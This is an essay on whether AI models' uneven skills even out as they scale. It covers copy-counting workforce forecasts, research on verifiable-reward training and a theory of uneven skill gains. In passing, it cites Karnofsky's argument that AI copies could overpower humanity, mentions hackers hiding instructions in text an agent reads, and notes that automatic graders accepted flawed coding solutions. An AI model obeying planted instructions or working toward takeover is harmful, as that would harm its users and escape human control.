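# Whether AI Systems' Weakest Skills Catch Up with Their Strongest as Models Scale

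## Uneven AI skills and the practice of counting copies as workers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do some intellectual work better than nearly anyone alive and fall short at other work that looks easier. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which hold the top two places in Epoch's own index of AI capability. Because the standard is a professional one, a model that misses it is below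 the people who do that job, but not necessarily below the average adult.

The same split appears within a single model. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

A capability profile is a model's level on each of many skills, usually compared with people. Jaggedness is how uneven that profile is relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People are uneven too, but their skills tend to be correlated, so someone who can prove a research-level theorem can almost certainly compare two decimals. Inferring that an AI model has an easy skill because it has a hard one fails often enough to be dangerous.

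Researchers measure most of the skills in a profile with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items meant to measure one ability. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its maximum, as they now do on FrontierMath Tier 4. After that, it can no longer show differences between those models or further progress. Because scores cannot rise past 100%, a weak skill will seem to catch up with a strong one whose benchmark is saturated, even if the strong skill is still improving. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier questions were in its training data.

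Some forecasts estimate how many copies of a model could run at once and count each copy as a worker. These forecasts depend a good deal on whether models' skills become less uneven as the models grow.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation that AI skills are uneven is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts at an adult level and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because people are not especially good at it. On this account, now known as Moravec's paradox, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to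 how hard it is for a machine.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released as a working paper in September 2023) introduced the word "jagged" for AI's uneven skills, in an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided, to set a baseline, and then worked, by random assignment, without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in how to prompt it. About half developed a new shoe for a neglected market, through 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet for this second assignment looked complete, but a careful reading of the interview notes would reveal details that changed the answer.

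Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks, worked about 25% faster and earned quality grades about 32% higher. But GPT-4 made them less accurate on the brand case, where 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the prompting course. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue in the interviews, and the consultants followed its answer. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, including the wrong ones.

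Only one task was outside the frontier, and the researchers had adjusted it in pretests until GPT-4 struggled with it. The experiment therefore shows that the boundary exists and that professionals cannot easily see it, but not how much of a consultant's work lies beyond it. It also measured the performance of people using a model rather than the model's own skill profile.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, shifted attention to the model itself. On 25 July 2024 he posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how models could solve complex mathematics problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to the study, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it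 before. Moravec's explanation does not easily extend to Karpathy's example, because comparing decimals is not a skill that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

Examples of uneven AI skills go out of date quickly. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, described chatbots that advised a software engineer to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, even though he needed to take his car there. The article also noted that many of the weaknesses identified in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. By November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, no longer found the jaggedness in simple errors. He had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding 1941 literature course by W. H. Auden as a website. His checks found no major errors, but the first version was joyless, and the first attempt to fix it was a children's game with bells.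 Once Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had noticed none of them itself. He was unsure how much his own instructions were to blame, which is a fair worry because gaps in taste and judgment are much harder to score than numerical errors.

### The copy-counting argument

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems no cleverer than humans could overpower humanity through numbers and resources. He took his framework from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power human-level AI would need.

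Karnofsky supposed that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies of the system. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work by one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or the work of 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and around 6% of the world's working-age population.

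The number of copies is N = C / (r × T), where C is the computation used to train the model, r is the computation one copy needs per second and T is how long the copies run. The choice of T matters a lot. If the chips took 100 days to train the model, they could perform another 10³⁰ operations in the next 100 days, enough to run more than a billion copies at once for that period. The inputs are also uncertain. Karnofsky set r at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that input to her figure would cut 300 million copies to 30 million. His conclusion would hold despite an error of that size, because 30 million skilled workers under one owner would still be extraordinary.

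The estimate is unreliable if it is wrong about what each copy can do. The formula does not measure ability. Karnofsky openly assumes that the system "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do", and under that assumption each copy counts as a remote worker. Without it, the formula still gives a number of copies for any model, but that number need not be a count of workers. GPT-4, which missed the clue in the interview notes, had a training cost and a running cost, so it had a copy count too. Epoch AI's count of digital workers is a more recent estimate of the same kind.

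### A job of ten tasks

An example shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each taking a person four hours a week. A model does eight of them well and cannot do the other two, and a company runs a million copies of it.

If the finished product needs all ten tasks, the copies can't complete it on their own. Suppose the company hires people for the two tasks the copies can't do. Each product then takes eight hours of human time, so one person can complete five a week, while an unaided worker completes one. A thousand people with a million copies produce as much as five thousand unaided workers, and increasing the number of copies to ten million would not change that. To match a million unaided workers, the company would need 200,000 people.

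The count is different for other jobs. If each task is valuable on its own, the million copies do the work of 800,000 people, or more if they work faster. If a related job consists only of the eight tasks, the simple count is correct.

In the all-or-nothing case, progress also raises output unevenly. When the model masters the ninth task, each person's output rises from five times the old level to ten times. When it masters the tenth, there is no longer a limit. The last weak skill to improve therefore matters more for counting workers than all the earlier ones.

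Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (2025) describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence, in two days. People would have needed about twelve work-years. The model could not email authors to ask for unpublished data, and although such gaps caused under 1% of the errors, an expert still had to deal with them. This trivial limitation prevented full automation, but when so little is left for people to do, a few experts can do an enormous amount of work.

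Unlike real companies, the invented company knows which two tasks to keep away from the model. The consultants in the brand case did not know when to avoid using AI, and they did worse than colleagues who had none. A team of people and AI can therefore do worse than the people would have done alone, which the ten-task arithmetic leaves out. However, companies can redesign jobs. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago whom Metz interviewed, expects that most jobs will lose some tasks to AI and keep others, which may leave workers time for "bigger things".

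### What catching up could mean

Debates about whether weak skills catch up often involve three separate questions: whether the weak skills improve at all, whether they improve as fast as the strong ones, and whether they pass human level.

A toy case in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how a model's weak areas can improve without catching up with its strong ones. Gans, an economist, pictures a model's knowledge as a bridge on pylons. Tasks close to a pylon are safe, and those in the middle of a long span are risky. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so anyone who crosses spends 80% of the way on the long ones, and the span they experience averages 6.8 metres. This is above the safety limit, which Gans sets at 6. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the experienced average to 3.4, which is within the limit. But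 the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

Measured in metres, though, the difference between the long and short gaps has halved, from six to three. Whether the long gaps are shrinking "as fast" as the short ones therefore depends on the scale used, and the same problem applies to any summary figure, such as the jaggedness index. The toy case also isn't evidence about real models. Its ratio stays constant because the new pylons are spaced evenly, whereas developers can work on the gaps that bother customers most.

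Counting copies as workers depends mainly on whether a model has reached human level, and an average adult, a skilled generalist and a specialist set very different bars. Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI skills stay uneven indefinitely but still surpass people's everywhere, because human ability is mostly fixed while AI improves across the board. Mollick doubts this, noting that models do not permanently learn from new tasks and that this gap may be harder to close than researchers expect. If Pueyo is right, though, lasting unevenness does little to weaken the copy-counting argument. By the time a model's weakest relevant skill reached a worker's level, its strongest would be far above it, and each copy would be worth more than one worker. Counting each copy as one worker would therefore overstate the workforce before that point and understate it afterward,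 and Karnofsky's population of merely human-level copies might never exist.

### Scale and time

"As models scale" and "over time" are easy to confuse because models have been scaling up for years. In the narrow sense, scaling means training larger models with more computation. Over time, developers also introduce new training methods, new tools and better ways to run a finished model.

The most important recent method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy called this the new major stage of training, typically using mathematics and code puzzles, and credited it with most of that year's progress. In the passage that MarketNews reposted, he said that models had stayed about the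 same size while reinforcement learning runs had become much longer, and that it was now possible to let a model think longer before answering.

Longer runs use more computation, so this is still scaling of a kind, but the extra computation goes to domains with automatic checks. Karpathy, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, thinks models "spike" in ability near those domains. More such training could make a model's skills more uneven, even if larger models and broader data had been making them more even, so a trend from one period may not hold in the other.

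A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have recorded a weak skill, even though changing how the harness handled the model's memory was enough to fix it.

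A chart of scores by release date can show that a weak skill has improved, but it combines the effects of all these causes. To credit the improvement to scale, researchers would have to compare larger and smaller models that share a training method and a harness.

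## The view that the profile evens out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added these causes of progress together rather than trying to separate them. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he extended the trends in computing power, algorithms and tools to the end of 2027. He found it "strikingly plausible" that they would lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence) by then. He meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher, and basically any other remote job.

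A forecast like that requires models' weak skills to reach human level soon. Others expect this because models have already acquired many skills they used to lack, or because they think AI systems will soon do the research that fixes their own weaknesses. These reasons are independent, so someone can reject Aschenbrenner's trend line and still expect automated research to fix the weak skills.

### One ladder from preschooler to researcher

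Aschenbrenner measures scale in "effective compute", the computation used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. He estimated that each factor grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold, so together they grow about tenfold a year. He labelled GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high schooler. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. His best guess was that it would grow by about 5 more in the next four years, so he expected another jump of the same size, from the high schooler to a model that outperforms people with doctorates.

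School years describe a human pattern of skills. A high schooler who can solve competition problems can also remember yesterday's lesson and work on an essay for a week. Giving each model a single school-year label therefore assumes that its weak skills are roughly level with its strong ones, or soon will be. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was "still somewhat uneven", but he argued that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that most of the failures came from "obvious ways models are still hobbled". GPT-4 had no long-term memory, had only a few tools for using a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. On this account, a model is usually weak at a skill because it lacks something that developers can often add for a fraction of the cost of training the model.

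Once models had the equipment, Aschenbrenner expected a "drop-in remote worker" that would read the company's documents like a new hire, message colleagues, use their software and work alone for weeks to finish a project. The copy-counting argument depends on such a worker. In the next chapter of Situational Awareness, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He used a different method from Karnofsky's, comparing the amount of text the chips could generate with that of a person who thinks at about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. But he too assumed that each copy could do the entire job.

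Missing equipment does explain some weak skills. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzles, once the harness preserved its reasoning, is a clear example. But Aschenbrenner chose each label on his ladder by what had impressed people about the model, so it tracks models' best performances. He called GPT-2 a "preschooler" partly because of a cherry-picked, half-coherent story about unicorns, though the model could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do. The ladder therefore doesn't show how fast models' weakest skills improve.

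In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner called the chart the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away, and said its vertical axis was her least favourite of all time. She accepted that something like the drop-in worker might exist one day, but doubted whether it would arrive before less complete systems had transformed everything else.

Aschenbrenner also conceded more than his summary suggests. In a note on long projects, he observed that the internet holds very little record of anyone's full reasoning over a month of work, and that models would need "a new kind of training" to learn it. This implies that the models did not have the skill all along. He acknowledged that progress might stall for lack of data, or produce expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

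Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expects the profile to even out but doubts that scaling alone will be enough. In January 2026 he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The next month, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), he named consistency as another gap behind models' "jagged intelligence".

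Even so, his dates for AGI are close. At Davos he stood by a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans by the end of the decade, according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum. By that definition, AGI requires even the weakest cognitive skill to reach human level, so his dates for AGI are also dates by which that would happen. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May he still broadly expected AGI in 2030 but saw 2029 as possible. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, about a year earlier than he forecast in the spring.

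### Strengths that were recently weaknesses

Michael Dickens makes a more modest case in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), on his blog Philosophical Multicore. He argues that AI's main strengths in 2026 were weaknesses in 2021, so it is a mistake to picture AI improving only at what it already does well, as many people do. AI first wrote working code in 2021, in snippets that a person had to check, and began writing code autonomously in 2025. In 2021 it could not do arithmetic reliably, in 2025 it could help with mathematics homework, and by August 2026 it was settling century-old conjectures every week.

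He advises caution about any multi-year plan in which AI does the things it is good at and people do the rest, because AI will probably have improved a lot at the rest by the time the plan produces results. The company in the ten-task example, which hires people for the two tasks its model cannot do, should not count on AI remaining unable to do them.

Dickens rightly argues that anyone who expects the list of AI skills to stay fixed is making a bold prediction against the evidence, but he does not strongly predict that AI will gain new skills, or in what order. His argument also leaves open whether the profile evens out. Models' abilities in code and mathematics went from below a schoolchild's level to far above nearly everyone's, overtaking their other skills and making the profile more uneven. Programs can often check answers in both fields, so progress there may be a poor guide to how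 quickly models will acquire taste or judgment.

Kirgis (2026) reviewed a wider range of abilities in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* in March 2026, and the results were mixed. On SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes, advanced high schoolers get about 75%. OpenAI's o1 had scored about half that, and roughly a year and a half later the best models were basically at human level. When Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton gave models the same tasks repeatedly, newer models were much more accurate, but the repeatability of their results had improved more slowly, and their paths and costs varied about as much as before. More capable models also tended to do worse on a test of whether they decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. So some weaknesses listed in 2024 would have been overcome by 2026 and others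 would have remained, and the record of acquired skills gives no way to predict which.

The way models acquire skills may also have changed. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang: "We used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale", whereas now "we put in the work to unlock each one". Reed's example is Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers. The company says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. If each new skill now takes that much labour, the pace at which models gained skills in the past is a poor basis for forecasting.

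### What a model falls back on

One reply to Wang's point does not depend on anyone unlocking anything. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet, gives it some competence at almost everything. Later reinforcement learning makes the model much stronger on the topics it is trained on, while its competence on other topics stays roughly where pretraining left it. A larger pretraining run raises that baseline in every area at once, including areas where no developer has noticed a problem.

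This could matter for counting workers even if strong skills stay far ahead. Suppose an average worker scores 100 on every task, and a model scores 300 on the tasks its developers trained for and 60 on the others. Better pretraining raises the 60 to 110 and the 300 to 400. The gap grows from 240 points to 290, but the model now beats the worker on every task. Much of a real job also consists of joining one task to the next, and being good at tasks its developers didn't train for might be enough for the model to do that.

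This argument is sound about the direction of change, but the speed is doubtful. If Karpathy is right about 2025, the extra computation was going mainly into longer reinforcement learning runs, which improve the skills that are already strong. Developers also have limited text left to add. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading models had already trained on much of the internet, and that repeating the same data more than about 16 times teaches them almost nothing further, though he thought developers would find a way around the problem. Reed objects that most of this text describes tasks without recording anyone doing them. He says Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it. More text of that kind might mostly improve the advice rather than the play.

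### AI research on AI's own weak skills

"We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," Aschenbrenner wrote in his second chapter. This argument does not depend on the ladder. A model could start out bad at robotics and event planning as long as it was an expert AI researcher, because copies of it would then develop systems that were good at the rest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described such a loop at Davos, in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next model, which speeds up work on the one after it. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and he found it very hard to see how closing the loop could take longer than a few years. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly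 expects the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, and he called for extreme caution. Both companies gain from such expectations, though they also see results that outsiders do not.

Repairing a weak skill takes four steps: detecting the gap, building data or a reward, training, and testing. The literature course that Claude Fable 5.2 built for Mollick, for example, was accurate but joyless. Someone first has to notice that joylessness is a failure. Agents could sort through millions of user complaints, but the model didn't flag the problem until Mollick objected. Someone then has to collect examples of lively pages or build a reward that rises as pages get livelier. Agents can produce both in bulk, but someone has to check that the reward favours lively teaching and not just superficial extras.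 Agents already do a good deal of the third step, training. Researchers then test the new model on unfamiliar requests and decide whether it has improved, which again requires people when the skill is a matter of taste. A program could do nearly all of this for arithmetic, because it can check a sum.

Kirgis describes an experiment on the training step, in which a research team gave leading models ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small open models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, raising the average benchmark score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The small models' own developers, with far greater resources, had trained versions that scored 51.1%. The leading models were doing real research work, but people had chosen the target.

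OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar picture of work inside the company. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as agents doing three days' work for every one a human researcher does. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they finished, so the figure has the same weakness as a count of copies. People still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

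Aschenbrenner foresaw this difficulty. If AI does 70% of a researcher's job, he wrote, the remaining 30% quickly becomes the bottleneck, and the last 10% may be especially hard. His best guess was that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. That is plausible if the remaining work is more of the same kind, but much less so if it is judgment. Hassabis told Amodei at Davos that choosing the question is much harder than answering it, and that it remains to be seen whether the self-improvement loop can run without a person in it. In May he told Axios that there had been only "soft self-improvement" so far, with coding agents making engineers more productive.

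Reed's main objection is that even fully automated AI research could improve only what it can measure, and most work has no good measure. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He notes that almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, would not have satisfied the software's maintainers, and coding is an easy case for measurement. For closing a funding round or negotiating with a militia, there is no archive of attempts to practise on, so learning more from each example does not help. He thinks simulation would not help much either, because nobody knows how real customers and rivals will react until they do. He therefore expects a data centre working alone to produce systems that do very well on tests but manage poorly.

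This objection is strong against a sudden, secret leap in every skill, but weaker against the profile evening out over several years. Reed himself expects deployment across the economy to lead eventually to superintelligence, and AI companies are already selling their models to businesses that do the work in question. He also accepts that a company could buy or build whole businesses to get the data. The hardest case for him is a model that learns on the job as people do, since new employees manage without an archive of attempts. He answers that researchers could not tell a good method for such learning from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. That may be true, but the software, science and office work inside a large AI company already involve quite varied problems.

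### What should happen if this view is right

If the profile evens out, models should match a given group of people on each new test of a weak skill sooner after its release than they did on earlier tests. The lag between a model reaching some level on a strong skill and a later model reaching that level on a weak one should also shrink. A quick win on a famous test would prove little, because developers may have trained for it, so better evidence would come from skills that nobody has targeted.

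The arguments also lead to different predictions. If skills are weak mostly because models lack good memory and tools, providing these should close many of the gaps without retraining. If pretraining raises the level a model falls back to on tasks that later training left out, a larger pretrained model given the same later training should do clearly better on those tasks. If Dickens is right, even stubborn weaknesses, such as inconsistency from one attempt to the next, should largely disappear within a few years. If automated research can repair weak skills, agents should need less human intervention on long tasks over time, and skills that no program can check should start to improve fast enough for customers to notice in their own work.

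## The view that the profile stays uneven

In her October 2025 talk, Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI may keep getting better while staying bad at things that matter. One of several reasons she gave is that skills no program can check may be among the last to improve. She thinks AI could eventually beat people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive well before then. She criticizes forecasts like Aschenbrenner's for skipping to the end of the trend line. She compares the years in between to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature will eventually even out but swirls and hot and cold patches persist for a long time. Her view is mainly about the order in which skills arrive and the time between them.

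### Work that is hard to hand over

A codebase is text, so a programmer can paste it into a model's context window, which holds everything the model can see at once. Toner contrasted this with the work of a colleague who manages finances through clumsy university portals. The colleague has to know which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and how to stay on good terms with those people. Little of this is intellectually demanding, but it is very hard to paste into a context window, and Toner bets that a model built to do this job for Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for the next customer. Running many copies of a model does not remove the problem, because a million copies sent to a million offices would all start out not knowing how their office works. New employees also start out this way, but they learn on the job, whereas models do not yet learn permanently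 from the tasks they do.

Other settings are hard because somebody wants the model to fail. A team of scientists using AI is entirely cooperative, but an agent that deals with the public has to cope with hackers, who can hide instructions in the text it reads, and a military system has an enemy working against it. Toner accepts that models are becoming harder to trick, but she sees big differences between industries in how much of that risk they can tolerate. Unlike a million employees, copies of one model also share their weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

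Karnofsky assumed only that each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely, but Toner argues that some remote work draws on decades of physical work. Her husband, a chemist, once worked in a German lab with a senior scientist who had 40 or 50 years of experience. That scientist could have advised him over a video call, so the advice counts as a "cognitive task" by the usual definition. Toner has a hard time imagining an AI system giving such advice well without ever having tinkered with the equipment.

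These are arguments from examples, and some of Toner's are dated. In one, Google's Gemini ran an online shop and attributed its problems to software bugs, when mostly it couldn't click in the right place. Within a year, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's computer use as state of the art. The university portals are a harder case, because accurate clicking is only a small part of that job.

Toner also insists that uneven AI would not be harmless or dull. A toy model in Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) helps explain why. Output is the product of the scores on each task in a job, so one badly done task can ruin the whole. Suppose a job has three tasks, and a person scores 1 on each while an AI scores 4, 4 and 0.05. The person alone produces 1 and the AI alone produces 0.8, so the AI looks slightly worse than the worker it would replace. But a company that gives the first two tasks to the AI and the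 third to the person gets 4 × 4 × 1, or 16. If the second and third tasks are too entangled to separate, the company does best by giving both to the person, and output falls to 4. An AI that produces less than a worker on its own can therefore still multiply what a worker produces. Coey adds that companies will have a strong incentive to reorganise messy jobs so that the tasks can be separated. Toner similarly expects an advantage for organisations that can change their processes quickly, and for new ones with no old processes to change.

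### How a checkable answer becomes training

Ease of verification has the clearest mechanism of Toner's reasons. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, and an automatic check finds four of them right. Training then makes the reasoning in those four a little more likely and the reasoning in the other 60 a little less likely. Nobody has to read the solutions, so developers can repeat the cycle millions of times and bring in harder problems as the easy ones stop being useful. For code, the check is whether the program runs and passes its tests.

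Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) lists three conditions for this kind of practice: the model must be able to start again, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Planning a conference for 500 people fails all three, because the organisers cannot hold the same conference again with a different caterer, a single attempt takes months, and the guests will disagree about whether it went well. Business strategy suits this practice even less, because results take years and depend on luck and rivals as well as on the strategy. A task's intellectual difficulty has little to do with whether it meets these conditions. One of Toner's examples is fitting several children's summer camps around their friends' plans, which isn't very taxing intellectually but would be quite difficult to turn into a reward.

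Karpathy wrote that for skills like these, developers have to fall back on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that ability generalises from the skills they did train. He named creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

By April 2026, Karpathy thought verification was only part of the explanation for uneven skills. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) argued that a skill also has to matter to the developers, and gave chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which some people took as a sign of general progress. Karpathy thinks this may have happened because somebody at OpenAI decided to add a lot of chess to the pretraining data. The example is a good reason not to treat improvement in one skill as improvement everywhere. However, nobody can say how much the extra games contributed without a version of GPT-4 that never saw them.

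Karpathy's account explains why models are uneven but does not imply that they will stay that way. He complained that models often write bloated, brittle code, and that they could not help him simplify microGPT, his minimal program for training a language model, even when he asked repeatedly. He suspects that training includes no good reward for elegance, and he sees no fundamental reason developers could not add one.

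### A fixed budget for many skills

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. Training consists of many small updates, and each update moves each skill by some amount. A skill's share of an update is its fraction of the total movement. Its weight is the sum of its shares over the training run, with bigger updates counting more, and the weights of all the skills add up to the training budget. A skill's gain is its level at the end of the run minus its level at the start.

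Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of the gains: take each skill's distance from the average gain, square it, and average the squares. (The jaggedness index used elsewhere describes the spread of a model's levels, which is a different thing.) Their main theorem is:

variance of gains ≥ α² × variance of weights − K

Here α is the smallest gain from a unit of training, and K is a correction that shrinks as the updates get smaller. This means that if training focuses mostly on a few skills, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount.

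Take two skills, coding and planning, and let each unit of training buy one point.

| Training budget | Gain in coding | Gain in planning | Variance of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units on each | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 on coding, 20 on planning | 80 | 20 | 900 |
| 160 on coding, 40 on planning | 160 | 40 | 3,600 |
| 80 and 20, but each unit also buys half a point in the other skill | 90 | 60 | 225 |

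With an 80–20 split, each gain is 30 points from the average of 50, so the variance is 900. Doubling the budget without changing the split raises planning's gain from 20 points to 40, but it also widens the gap between the two gains from 60 points to 120, so scale alone doesn't make the gains more even in this example.

Transfer between skills can narrow the gap. When half of the gain from each unit of training carries over to other skills, the gap shrinks to 30 points. Shu and Wei describe transfer with a coupling coefficient between −1 and 1, which depends on how far the changes that would improve one skill would also improve the other. If it is negative, training one skill damages the other. They also prove that spending more of a fixed budget on one skill lowers the guaranteed gains in the rest, but that proof leaves out synergy between skills. Much of the disagreement over whether the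 profile will even out concerns the size of this coefficient, which Shu and Wei do not estimate for any real model.

The main theorem also proves less than it seems to. Shu and Wei define a skill's share by how much the updates move it, so saying that shares are unequal is almost the same as saying that gains are unequal. The proof also works only if a unit of training produces the same gain throughout the run, which the theorem does not state. Suppose coding's 80 units come early and add half a point each, while planning's 20 come late and add two points each. Both skills gain 40 points, so the variance is zero, but the formula gives a lower bound of 225 before the small correction.

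Unequal gains can make a profile flatter. A model that starts at 10 in coding and 70 in planning, then gains 80 points in coding and 20 in planning, ends at 90 in both.

Shu and Wei's predictions are more useful than the proof. They expect larger models trained on a narrow objective to improve broadly but stay uneven to some minimum degree, and they expect neglected skills to recover when developers add objectives for them. They ran no experiments, so both predictions are untested.

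### Where progress has sped up

If checkable rewards cause much of the unevenness, progress in mathematics and code should have sped up once developers began to rely on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores on four measures of progress and compares how well each predicts the scores of later models. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, predicted best on three of the measures: Epoch's general capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. On these three measures, reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary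 models.

Epoch points out that these three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check. The study has no measure of such a skill, so it can't show whether progress there sped up as much. It also can't show that the rewards alone caused the speed-up, because developers started to use more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they began to let models think for longer.

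The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Progress on it has not accelerated. A program can score this test, so if checkability were enough, progress should have accelerated as it did on the other measures. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions, which fits Karpathy's later view that developers also have to care about a task. However, the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect.

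In his review of 2025, which a blog reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks because they are almost by construction verifiable environments. Developers can train on tasks very like those in the test, so benchmark evidence leans towards the skills that this kind of training improves most.

### Judging research

The sharpest contrast is between solving mathematics problems and judging research proposals. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

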